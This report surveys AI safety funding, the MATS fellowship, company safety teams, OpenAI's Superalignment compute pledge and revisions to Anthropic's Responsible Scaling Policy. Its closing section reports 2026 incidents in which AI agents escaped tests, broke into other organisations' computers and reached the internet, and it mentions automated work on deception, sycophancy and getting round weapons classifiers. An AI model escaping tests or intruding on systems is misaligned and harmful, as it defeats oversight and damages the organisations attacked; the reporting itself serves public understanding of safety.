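The estimate leaves out the largest and least certain promise. Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth about $112 billion in all at the offer price. In the S-1, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled the amounts, dates or recipients.

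The founders would also keep control of the company if they gave away the shares. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) describes a special share that would give the founders a combined 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A founder could give away 98% of their stake and still have a say in how those votes are cast. A separate trust could still appoint most of the board.

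### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, owns about 26% of the company. That stake was worth roughly $220 billion at OpenAI's valuation of about $850 billion earlier in 2026. The foundation plans to give away $1 billion in 2026, less than 0.5% of the stake's value, and had announced $130 million in grants by the summer.

Only part of this money is for AI safety. The foundation also funds life sciences, communities and work on AI's economic impact. Perhaps $250 million of the $1 billion will go to what it calls AI resilience, but that includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, runs the resilience team, which had about two people in mid-2026.

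### How much could reach AI safety

The headline figures mix the value of shares, pledges of those shares and money that charities can spend. The table separates them and uses a price of $87.64 a share for all Anthropic stock.

| Source | Paper value | What the owner has committed | When money can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Shares are in a company that Anthropic owns | No timetable |
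| Anthropic employees' pledges | $21 billion | Pledges through the company's programme | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's matching shares | $49 billion | A match for employees' pledges | Depends on employees' gifts |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | $118 billion | Revocable promises | Partly from spring 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $220 billion | $1 billion in 2026 | $130 million announced by summer 2026 |

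The delay comes mainly from lockups, which are agreements not to sell shares for a set period after a company goes public. Most of Anthropic's shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell and the founders up to 365, though both periods could end sooner depending on when the company reports its results.

After that, some of the money may sit in donor-advised funds. A donor who puts shares into one of these accounts gives them up irrevocably and gets the tax relief at once, but can recommend grants whenever she likes, because the law sets no annual minimum. Adam Nash, chief executive of Daffy, which provides these accounts to Anthropic's employees, told the Associated Press that people in AI are already giving and will give faster than earlier donors. He has an interest in saying so, and a new millionaire with a demanding job and no adviser could easily leave the account untouched for years.

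No share of Anthropic's money has been publicly earmarked for AI safety. Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) quotes the company as saying the fund might make "large donations to traditional nonprofits or direct distributions to specific populations". The company also gave the labour market as an example. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has talked about disease research and shared prosperity, and her brother Dario, the chief executive, presented the founders' pledge as an answer to concentrated wealth.

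The company's existing commitments follow the same pattern. It has promised $200 million to study and address AI's effects on work, $150 million for a fellowship that places young people in non-profits to help them use AI, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. Recipients of the first $500,000 of the San Francisco money included a food bank and a firefighters' toy programme.

A worked example shows what the fund could mean for the field. Suppose that it holds $80 billion, pays out 5% a year and spends a tenth of that on AI safety:

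$80 billion × 0.05 × 0.10 = $400 million a year

This equals Coefficient's published AI safety grants for 2025. It would have raised that year's philanthropic total by nearly three quarters, but would add less than a quarter to the $1.8 billion projected for 2026.

All three assumptions are open to doubt. At $87.64 a share, the answer falls to about $370 million. The 5% is the legal minimum for private foundations, and the fund doesn't have to follow it. The tenth for safety is made up, and it affects the answer most. If safety received 1%, the field would get $40 million a year, about what the Survival and Flourishing Fund already gives. If Anthropic decided to spend 10% of the fund each year and give safety 30% of that, the field would get $2.4 billion, more than all its philanthropic funders together plan to give in 2026.

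### Whether the field can absorb the money

Even $400 million a year would be a lot to spend well. At $300,000 per researcher, the cost that *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* assumed for company staff in 2016, it would pay for more than 1,300 people, compared with about 1,100 in the whole field in September 2025. Whether the money could be spent well depends on the field's absorptive capacity, meaning how much it can spend in a year without a sharp fall in the quality of the work it funds.

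People who think the limit is close point first to a shortage of grantmakers. Julian Hazell, who works at Coefficient, estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants. Tyler John, a former Coefficient grantmaker, says that good proposals there waited too long or failed because nobody had time to assess them properly. Founders and managers are also scarce. An organisation that triples its budget has to recruit people it does not yet know how to manage, and the staff who could train them are busy doing the research.

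More money can make this worse, because funders who lack time to investigate tend to copy one another. A few well-known groups then get more than they can use, while unusual but promising projects get nothing. Researchers also spend much of their time explaining their work to donors.

Money from a windfall can also disappear. Bankman-Fried's Future Fund gave roughly $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022, a few months before it collapsed. Some people had left jobs to start organisations with the new money. They then had to compete with many more applicants for the amount of funding that had existed before, and some recipients had to return grants. Anthropic's shares can also fall, although it is a very different business from a fraudulent cryptocurrency exchange.

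The opposing view is that money can build the missing capacity, and the best evidence for it is Coefficient's record. As its technical safety team tripled, its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. According to Hazell, the benefit per dollar stayed about the same. If he is right, Coefficient had plenty of good projects in 2024 and too few people to evaluate them. But his estimate is a funder's assessment of its own grants, made before most of the results were in. It also covers growth from a small base, so it is weak evidence about the effects of a jump to several billion dollars.

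Some charities outside AI safety have started preparing. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has raised investment to build a supply chain for phones so that it can reach more people if donations surge. A safety funder could similarly train grantmakers and pay for managers before the shares can be sold.

Another proposal is to pay for results, which reduces the need to judge applicants in advance. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for a privately built spacecraft, and 26 teams spent more than $100 million trying to win it. In 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless car that could cross a desert. Every entry failed. DARPA doubled the prize, and five vehicles finished the course the next year. Leading members of two teams later founded Google's driverless car project.

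These successes had clear goals, and anyone could see when they had been met. AI safety rarely has such goals, because a model that passes every test may still behave badly after release. Prizes should work better for narrow tasks, such as reproducing a paper's main result or finding a specific flaw. They also favour people who can afford to work for months without pay.

The evidence supports fast growth in grantmaking staff and steady growth in grants, but it is too thin to show that the field could use ten times its present budget within a year or two. Whether it could depends on how quickly junior researchers become good enough to lead others, and money can speed that up only to a point.

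### Paying for safety with AI companies' shares

Money from Anthropic's founders and employees could make the field less dependent on Coefficient. About half of the company's 5,300 employees take part in the donation programme, and they will hold a wider range of views than one foundation does. But all their money comes from Anthropic shares. If an evaluator found a serious danger in Anthropic's next model, the news could lower the share price and leave these donors with less money to fund evaluations.

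Critics expect the bias to affect which subjects get funded. Donors who made their fortunes at Anthropic mostly believe that a careful company can build very powerful AI safely. They will favour technical research that helps companies do so, and will be less keen on campaigns to halt development. Some of the campaigners believe that such research does harm, because it reassures the public while the race continues. Even if they are wrong, a field funded mainly by Anthropic money might neglect the question of whether companies should build these systems at all.

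The funders have answered only part of this. Tuna and Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic, and a spokesperson told the New York Times that they moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. That deals with private gain, but the non-profit still benefits when Anthropic does well. Anthropic's employees can choose their own causes, which makes their gifts more independent than the company's. Anthropic has promised to give more details in the coming months about how the Public Benefit Fund will be governed. Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but told the Associated Press that he would wait for evidence of what was happening. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, accused the company of seeking public favour while keeping control and resisting disclosure.

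The fund could answer much of the objection by giving a fixed sum to trustees whom Anthropic cannot dismiss and letting them sell the shares immediately. The trustees could then support a critic of Anthropic without risking their own budget. Some recipients will still refuse the money, since certain evaluators, including METR, turn down funding linked to the companies they test.

### The shortage of money for lobbying

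Much of this wealth cannot pay for attempts to change the law. Good Ventures is a private foundation, so US law forbids it to fund political campaigns and sharply limits its support for lobbying. Its grants go mostly to charities registered under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Lobbying groups usually register under section 501(c)(4), and donors get no charitable tax deduction for supporting them. As a result, groups that want to put research findings into law can struggle for money even when the charities that produced the findings are well funded.

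The Public Benefit Fund will not close this gap, because Anthropic has ruled out using it for lobbying or political giving. The company does give to political groups directly. In 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that advocates AI safeguards. That is more than most safety funders gave to the whole field in 2025, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in which safeguards become law.

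Individual donors have the most freedom, because they can support a lobbying group or an unpopular campaign without having to protect a foundation's reputation. But they have to decide whether to do this before they put their shares into a donor-advised fund, because they cannot take the shares back afterwards to pay for a campaign. Anthropic works with providers of these funds, so the most convenient way for many employees to give will also rule out most lobbying.

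## A training programme: MATS and the shortage of senior researchers

Donors can buy more AI safety research only if there are people able to do it. MATS, a non-profit with offices in Berkeley and London, pays newcomers to train under experienced researchers for about three months. It began in late 2021, and 631 people had taken part by September 2026. Ryan Kidd, writing for MATS, called it the largest AI safety research fellowship.

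MATS depends on the same few philanthropists as much of the field does. Kidd described it as "well-funded by Coefficient Giving", and it also receives money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview. Two earlier rounds of the programme received $3.4 million, according to *MATS Research*, a grant page from when Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy.

MATS affects oversight by supplying people; it has no authority over companies. Its graduates work at organisations including METR, the UK's AI Security Institute, Coefficient Giving and the AI companies.

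### From application to extension

About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 fellowship, and MATS made offers to about 120, or a little over 5%. A 2026 analysis, unsigned but apparently written inside MATS, describes the selection process. Applicants described their experience and picked the kinds of research that interested them. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short, then scored the rest. For experimental research, research skills counted for half of the score, technical skills such as programming and mathematics for 35%, and soft skills for 15%.

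The 600 or so applicants with the best scores could then apply to particular mentors. The mentors ranked them, and MATS offered places to those near the top. Depending on the mentor, applicants may also face interviews, coding tests, trial tasks and reference checks.

This process is not very good at predicting who will do well. Scores on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test, predicted who got in but barely correlated with the ratings mentors later gave their fellows. All the information in the application together explained 8% to 34% of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort. Prediction is always harder within a group that has already passed a strict selection. Even so, many rejected applicants would probably have done as well as some of those MATS accepted.

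The next fellowship runs from 19 January to 10 April 2027. Fellows carry out a research project with their mentor, who may work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or a non-profit. A research manager helps them plan the project and deal with obstacles. MATS pays each fellow $6,400 a month and covers housing, meals and travel. It also provides up to $16,000 a month for computing power on technical projects and up to $8,000 for other projects. The terms have improved since autumn 2026, when MATS paid $5,000 a month, with $8,000 for computing.

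Fellows can then apply for a further 6 to 12 months of funded research at $7,680 a month. More than 80% of applicants get the extension. It matters because employers want to see a serious piece of finished research, and three months is often too short to complete one.

Before MATS raised its rates, Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. A fellow who used the whole technical computing allowance would now spend more than that on computing alone.

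### What becomes of the fellows

According to MATS, 10% of alumni have co-founded an AI safety organisation, and three quarters of those who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security. An earlier figure, for people who took part before 2025, was 80%. MATS does not explain the difference, but it may be because recent graduates have had less time to find a job.

Neither MATS's main web page nor a survey of its alumni shows what share of them join AI companies. The web page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta among their employers but doesn't give the number each has hired. The survey has a column for frontier companies, but it overlaps with the column for AI safety organisations. This gap is important because a graduate who tests models at METR and one who improves them at OpenAI have very different effects on risk, and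 a donor might want to fund only one of them.

An older result suggests that frontier companies were once hard to join. MATS followed up with the people who had stayed on for its spring 2024 extension and found that 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months, many of them as independent researchers. Most had hoped to join a frontier company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded.

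MATS collected all these figures itself. Its survey in the third quarter of 2025 had 123 respondents, and alumni with successful careers were more likely to answer. The survey also had no comparison group. Someone who wants to work on AI safety and beats 19 out of 20 applicants to a research fellowship has a good chance of working in the field without it.

MATS could learn more about its effect on people's careers by following the applicants who narrowly missed a place. About 63 people were on the summer 2026 waiting list. Because applications predict performance poorly, applicants just above and just below the cut-off should be similar. A difference in their later careers would therefore be fairly good evidence of what MATS adds. Some of those who missed out will have joined another fellowship, which would make MATS's effect look smaller.

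Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 alumni mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to what the field can do, but a stronger CV may only change which of two capable people gets a job.

### What employers said they lacked

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman conducted interviews for MATS with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They came from AI companies, non-profits, for-profit safety organisations, think tanks, funders and government bodies. Most interviews were about technical work, so the findings about policy jobs are based on a smaller sample.

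The main shortage was of senior people who can supervise others, and it sometimes persisted even where there was money to hire. Each senior person can guide only a few juniors before the quality of the guidance falls, so an organisation that grows too fast overwhelms its senior staff. Employers also struggled to find people with "research taste", the ability to pick a promising question, keep a project to a manageable size and decide what to do next without constant advice. For policy jobs they wanted direct experience of government, since many technically strong candidates do not know which agencies exist or how officials make policy.

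Teichman sorted technical researchers into types. "Iterators" run experiments quickly within an established line of research. "Connectors" open new lines of research. "Amplifiers" manage projects and turn technical work into action. Employers were mostly hiring iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years.

The employers had six suggestions for training programmes:

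- Observe candidates for longer, because a three-month project often fails to show whether someone can work without close supervision.
- Run four-week work trials, which produce less research but let an employer assess four or five times as many people.
- Have mentors write references to a standard form. Ordinary academic references are of little use, since, as one person put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".
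- Give fellows practice on large shared codebases like those the companies use.
- Place future policy staff in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks while they train.
- Teach fellows about the wider field, including forecasting, the economics of computing power and the assumptions behind different research programmes.

The first two are compatible because they serve different purposes. A long placement, which MATS's extension already provides, shows whether someone can lead research. A short one is a cheap way to find people who suit a particular team.

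The study is a useful account of what employers believe, but MATS chose the organisations and benefits if they conclude that fellowships are essential. Nor has anyone checked how well the predictions in MATS's previous report, from 2024, turned out. When a reader asked, Teichman said his impression was that the broad categories had held up but the emphasis had shifted.

### How the shortage sustains itself

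Because supervisors have so little time, employers look for people who need little supervision. They hire experienced researchers, or juniors whom a trusted colleague has worked with. Other juniors don't get the supervised practice they need to become supervisors themselves, so the shortage continues.

A small model with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the field has 100 mentors, each supervising two juniors. A junior needs five years of supervised work before she can supervise others. Half of those who finish become mentors, and ten existing mentors leave each year.

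New mentors each year = (100 × 2 ÷ 5) × 0.5 = 20

After the departures, the field gains ten mentors in a year. About 60 junior posts open up, 40 because people have finished their training and 20 because there are ten more mentors. If fellowships produce 300 graduates a year, 240 of them find no supervised post. Doubling the number of graduates would not add any mentors, so 540 would be left without a supervised post.

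The table shows what happens when other numbers change. Each case starts with 100 mentors and shows the full effect of the change, even where that would take years.

| Case | New mentors a year | Gain after ten leave |
|---|---|---|
| Two juniors per mentor, five years of training | 20 | 10 |
| Twice as many fellowship graduates | 20 | 10 |
| One junior per mentor | 10 | 0 |
| Four juniors per mentor, five years of training | 40 | 30 |
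| Four juniors per mentor, but training takes ten years | 20 | 10 |
| Two juniors per mentor, plus 20 experienced recruits from other fields | 40 | 30 |

If every organisation cuts back to one junior per mentor, the field stops growing, even though the decision may be sensible for each of them. Employers also have less reason to train people who may soon leave. Giving mentors more juniors helps only if the quality of supervision does not fall.

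MATS has run into this limit. In winter 2024–25 it failed to recruit as many extra mentors as it had hoped, and accepted only 77 people. It now has about 100 mentors, many of them at AI companies, for a cohort of about 120. A mentor who spends her spare hours on a fellow has fewer left for junior colleagues. If mentors' time is the scarce resource, the $40,800 cost per fellow understates what the field gives up to train one.

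Recruiting experienced people from elsewhere would reduce the shortage fastest, and MATS has started to do this. In August 2026 it announced a residency of 6 to 24 months for up to 30 people a year. One track is for established researchers from neighbouring fields, such as machine learning professors. Another offers a two-year staff researcher position as an alternative to a doctorate or a first academic post, and a third supports founders. But the residency is designed around each person's own research, so it will ease the shortage only if enough residents go on to supervise others.

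Supervision isn't the only constraint. Some of the larger organisations in Teichman's study had people to supervise new staff but could not get approval for the posts. Some fellowships receive thousands of applications but still don't fill all their places, which suggests that too few applicants meet their standards or that the fellowships are poor at recognising good ones.

### Researchers and everyone else

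Many people in the field believe that its training programmes produce the wrong mix of graduates. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations have published about hiring, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from research fellowships in 2026, about twice as many people as worked in the whole field in September 2025. The review also found 15 to 20 fellowships for policy and governance, with perhaps several hundred graduates a year, and very few programmes for people who want to run organisations. These totals are rough, because the review's author had been in AI safety for only four months and relied heavily on material from MATS.

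An organisation can't employ many more researchers until somebody manages its recruitment, budgets and contracts. According to the review, a good head of operations may allow it to hire several researchers, but such people are hard to find. Openings for generalists attract hundreds of applicants, but almost none satisfy the employer. Managers often have to choose between a junior who knows the field and an experienced administrator who does not.

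The existing programmes may make this worse. A fellowship is the usual way to show commitment to AI safety and meet future employers, and most fellowships select for research ability. Someone who would make an excellent manager but a mediocre researcher may therefore never get in. Organisations then choose leaders from among their researchers, who may have no talent for leading. Researchers also tend to have higher status in the field than the people who run its organisations, so a good researcher who becomes a director tends to lose status.

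One reply is that a researcher can learn to manage people, but a manager with no technical training will find it hard to judge which project deserves more staff. This is a good argument for choosing research managers from among researchers, but not for filling jobs in finance or law, where organisations already hire from outside the field.

Research fellowships also produce founders. Apollo Research began with people who met at MATS, and its head, Marius Hobbhahn, says it "almost certainly would not have happened" otherwise. Founders need to know and trust one another, and the fellowship let Apollo's founders see one another's work before committing to anything. The review suggests that the field has too few founders, but it found no solid evidence of this.

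MATS has responded to the criticism by opening a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026, and it also runs one for policy and governance. The review had claimed that there were almost no candidates with field-building experience outside AI safety and effective altruism. One reader thought the search for staff was too narrow and pointed to environmental, labour and religious movements, particularly the Sierra Club, an American environmental group with about four million members. People from these movements would need to learn about AI but would already know how to build an organisation.

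There is a stronger case for training more operations staff than for training more founders, because several employers have separately reported failing to fill senior operations posts. Even this evidence is mostly anecdotal, and no one in the field has ever counted its vacancies by type of job.

### Routes into government and into companies

A policy placement fellowship puts a specialist to work inside a government office, usually for a fixed period, to learn how it operates. Teichman's interviewees thought this far more valuable than completing a policy project alone. Much of what an official knows, such as when to raise a proposal or how to work with someone from the other party, is hard to learn from books.

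These routes are narrower than MATS. Some government posts are open only to citizens, or to people with a security clearance or a degree in law or policy. Fellows have to live near the institution, which generally means Washington for American policy and Brussels for European policy. MATS accepts people of any nationality, provides visa support and sometimes lets exceptional candidates take part remotely.

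Who funds a placement also matters more than who funds a research fellowship. If a donor pays the salary of someone who advises a legislator on AI, critics may reasonably ask whether she works for the legislator or the donor. A government that pays the salary itself avoids this problem but can offer only its normal pay.

Companies have their own training routes. The Anthropic Fellows Program supports researchers who work with the company's staff on safety questions. It is separate from Anthropic's fellowship that places young people in non-profits. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026), a paper from the programme, describes a system that finds and corrects a model's safety failures with little human help. The system reduced the rate of several kinds of failure, including political bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

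Teichman found that AI companies separate safety research from building safety measures into products. Engineers who build these measures have to make a model less harmful without making it worse at programming or at following instructions, and nobody can practise that outside a frontier company. The companies mostly fill these jobs with engineers they already employ, so an outsider with a fellowship has a better chance of getting a research post.

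The disadvantage of a company fellowship is that the company influences which questions fellows learn to ask. A fellow who hopes for a permanent job has little reason to study whether the company should slow down. MATS is more independent, but not completely, since many of its mentors work for AI companies. A government placement gives someone the most practice in telling companies what to do, but probably the least in testing their models' capabilities.

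### What automation changes

A training programme has to prepare people for the jobs that will exist when they finish. Some of Teichman's interviewees at frontier companies said that AI had completely changed how their teams worked within three years. AI agents now write whole features of a program. Senior engineers get more out of these agents because they notice and correct bad code, while juniors often accept it and leave colleagues to rewrite it later. The organisations expected that they would need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years.

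Anthropic has tested how far alignment research can be automated. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to correct ten known failures in a model, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards). The agents proposed training methods and data, and tried to improve the model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once without making it much less capable overall. Chen did the work as an Anthropic fellow.

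The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used, to simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and to models up to 4.7 times larger than the one they had worked on. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, reports that the agents closed 85% of the safety gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers.

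The gap is the difference between the model's original score and a perfect one. If a model originally scored 60 out of 100, closing 85% of the gap would raise its score to 94, and closing 20% would raise it to 68. The agents reached their result through repeated testing, so part of their advantage may have come from the number of attempts they could make.

The most important finding for training is that agents given ideas from human researchers as a starting point did no better than the other agents. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need direction from experienced researchers. If that were true of alignment research in general, the shortage of supervisors would soon matter much less.

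It probably isn't true in general. The study covers failures that researchers had already identified and could measure with public benchmarks. Somebody had to recognise that models flatter their users, decide that it mattered and design a test before any agent could work on the problem. People also still have to judge whether a correction has worked or has only taught the model to pass the test. Anthropic sells the model that did the research, which is another reason for outside groups to repeat the experiment.

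The interviews and the experiment both suggest that programmes should expect less demand for people who carry out a known series of experiments, and more for those who can find new failures, design tests and catch mistakes in an agent's work. MATS could train fellows in these skills, for instance by giving them automated research with hidden errors and grading them on what they find.

Automation could also remove the work through which juniors learn. Many researchers learn to recognise a bad result by running other people's experiments. If agents do this tedious work faster, an organisation has even less reason to hire a junior, and the field moves towards the row of the table where it stops producing extra mentors. Agents might instead save mentors enough time to take on more juniors, who would then practise judging research much earlier in their careers. The outcome will depend partly on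 whether funders pay organisations to train people as well as to produce research. On the model's assumption of five years' training, a fellow who starts in January 2027 would be ready to supervise others in 2032.

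## Safety teams and pause pledges inside AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each employ safety teams to study the dangers of the company's models. These teams test models, train them to behave better, build safeguards against misuse and advise on whether a model is ready for release. The company pays these teams, supplies their computing power and can overrule them.

In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling future AI systems, and Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Neither promise lasted three years, but both companies paused some of their training in the second half of 2026.

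### The case for working inside a company

Safety researchers at an AI company get higher pay and more computing power than a university can offer, and they can also study a model before its release, along with the data and methods used to produce it.

Safety teams can also change their company's product. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic began using classifiers that its staff had developed. These programs check users' requests and the model's answers, and block help with chemical and biological weapons. An academic who invented the same method would have had to persuade a company to adopt it.

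In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that one careful company also improves its rivals, an effect he calls the "Race to the Top". When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He offers no figures, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's.

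Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that staying there speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. If even the best practices are inadequate, the first race does not make up for the second. They disagree about how much of the danger careful engineering can remove. Amodei thinks good choices can make the risks very small. Someone who doubts that anyone knows how to control a superintelligent system could see a talented safety team as helping a project that should not go ahead.

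### Superalignment and the 20% pledge

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, and most of the company's alignment researchers joined. They had four years to find out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, mostly from specialised chips.

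In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reports that six people familiar with the team's work said OpenAI never came close to delivering that share. One of them said the company had not explained how to calculate the 20%. The table shows three possible readings, taking OpenAI's compute in July 2023 as 100 units. The figures in the last row are only illustrative.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
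|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 20% spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 20%, mostly in the last year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 |

According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on its oldest hardware. Under the third reading of the pledge, OpenAI could have given the team that little and still been on schedule. The pledge also covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the team's share of the total would have shrunk as the company bought more chips.

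A generous reading does not explain why OpenAI's leaders refused the team's requests. The company set compute budgets each quarter, and researchers who needed more before the next budget could ask for "flex" compute. Kahn's sources said that senior managers routinely turned the team down, though it was using far less than 20%. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn. The team published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but it lacked the chips for its more ambitious ideas.

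Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. He had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said the problems had existed from the beginning. Both accounts may well be true, with the team short of compute from the start and the shortage worsening after Sutskever's departure.

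Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. By August, nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as a person) had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

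OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions about the compute. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, publicly thanked Leike and said that safety work had to keep improving. They wanted more testing of models under development and less theory about future ones. Testing finds faults that engineers can correct now, which is a good argument for this approach. But the approach gave up much of the preparation for future systems that OpenAI had set up Superalignment to do.

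### How Anthropic's if-then commitments worked

An if-then commitment is a promise to have a stated protection in place once a model reaches a stated capability. It is a response to the timing problem, since nobody has to predict when the capability will arrive. The company only has to recognise the capability when it appears and have the protection ready.

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company named dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and tested its models for them. A model that crossed a threshold needed stricter safeguards, grouped into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

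Under its original pledge, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not meet the requirements for its next model. The pledge, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, did not depend on what other companies did.

Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing staff to develop the weapons classifiers, which were part of level 3. The company applied level 3 as a precaution, although it was not sure that its models had crossed the threshold.

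Anthropic also amended the standard in the month it had to meet it. On 14 May 2025 it dropped the requirement that level 3 security protect models from theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger at this level came much more from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards than from the few employees who might be able to steal a model. That may be correct, but Anthropic could make the change without the agreement of anyone outside the company.

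### Version 3.0 and the end of the unconditional pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update so far. In it, Anthropic separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and declines to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone.

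Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. In February, that term meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

- Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
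- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

One careless competitor at the frontier is enough to release Anthropic from both promises. This will be normal if Amodei is right that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes that passage from Amodei's November essay.

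The main reason for the change was competition. Anthropic argued that if one company stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

Anthropic gave three further reasons. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. By 2026 its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave unclear results, and more powerful models are available before such trials finish. Second, government had moved more slowly than the company had hoped. Third, some of the protections it expected to need at higher levels, such as security against the most capable state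 hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic could have written easy requirements for those levels and then met them, but said that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that some outsiders concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would later beg to be released.

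Anthropic's argument about competition is reasonable, because a pause does little for safety if it only changes which company builds a dangerous model first. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and it could have written the exception then. It let people believe that it would stop whatever its competitors did, and some of them probably defended or joined the company for that reason. The critics are right that the change makes later promises less believable, even if the new policy is more realistic.

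The replacement relies on public disclosure. Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, along with a roadmap of safety goals that it describes as public targets, not hard commitments. It met one goal on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early, by building an automated system that finds ways round its biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company judged the result itself.

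Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four times since February. The changelog in version 3.4 shows that some changes tightened the policy and others loosened it. In April the company added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the separate body that can appoint most of its board, the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. In July it stopped promising completely unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, though at least 200 employees will still get them.

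### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from several companies escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' computers. The table lists the main decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic alongside these incidents.

| Date | Decision | Before or after an incident |
|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic moves about 150 product engineers to security | Before that summer's disclosures |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
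| Announced 31 August | Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments for several weeks | After it found that its models had broken into three organisations |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models for 11 days | After a research model reached the internet |
| 28 September | News emerges that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Before release, after warnings from its researchers |
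| Announced 30 November | Anthropic delays its next model by at least six weeks | Not prompted by an incident, according to Anthropic |

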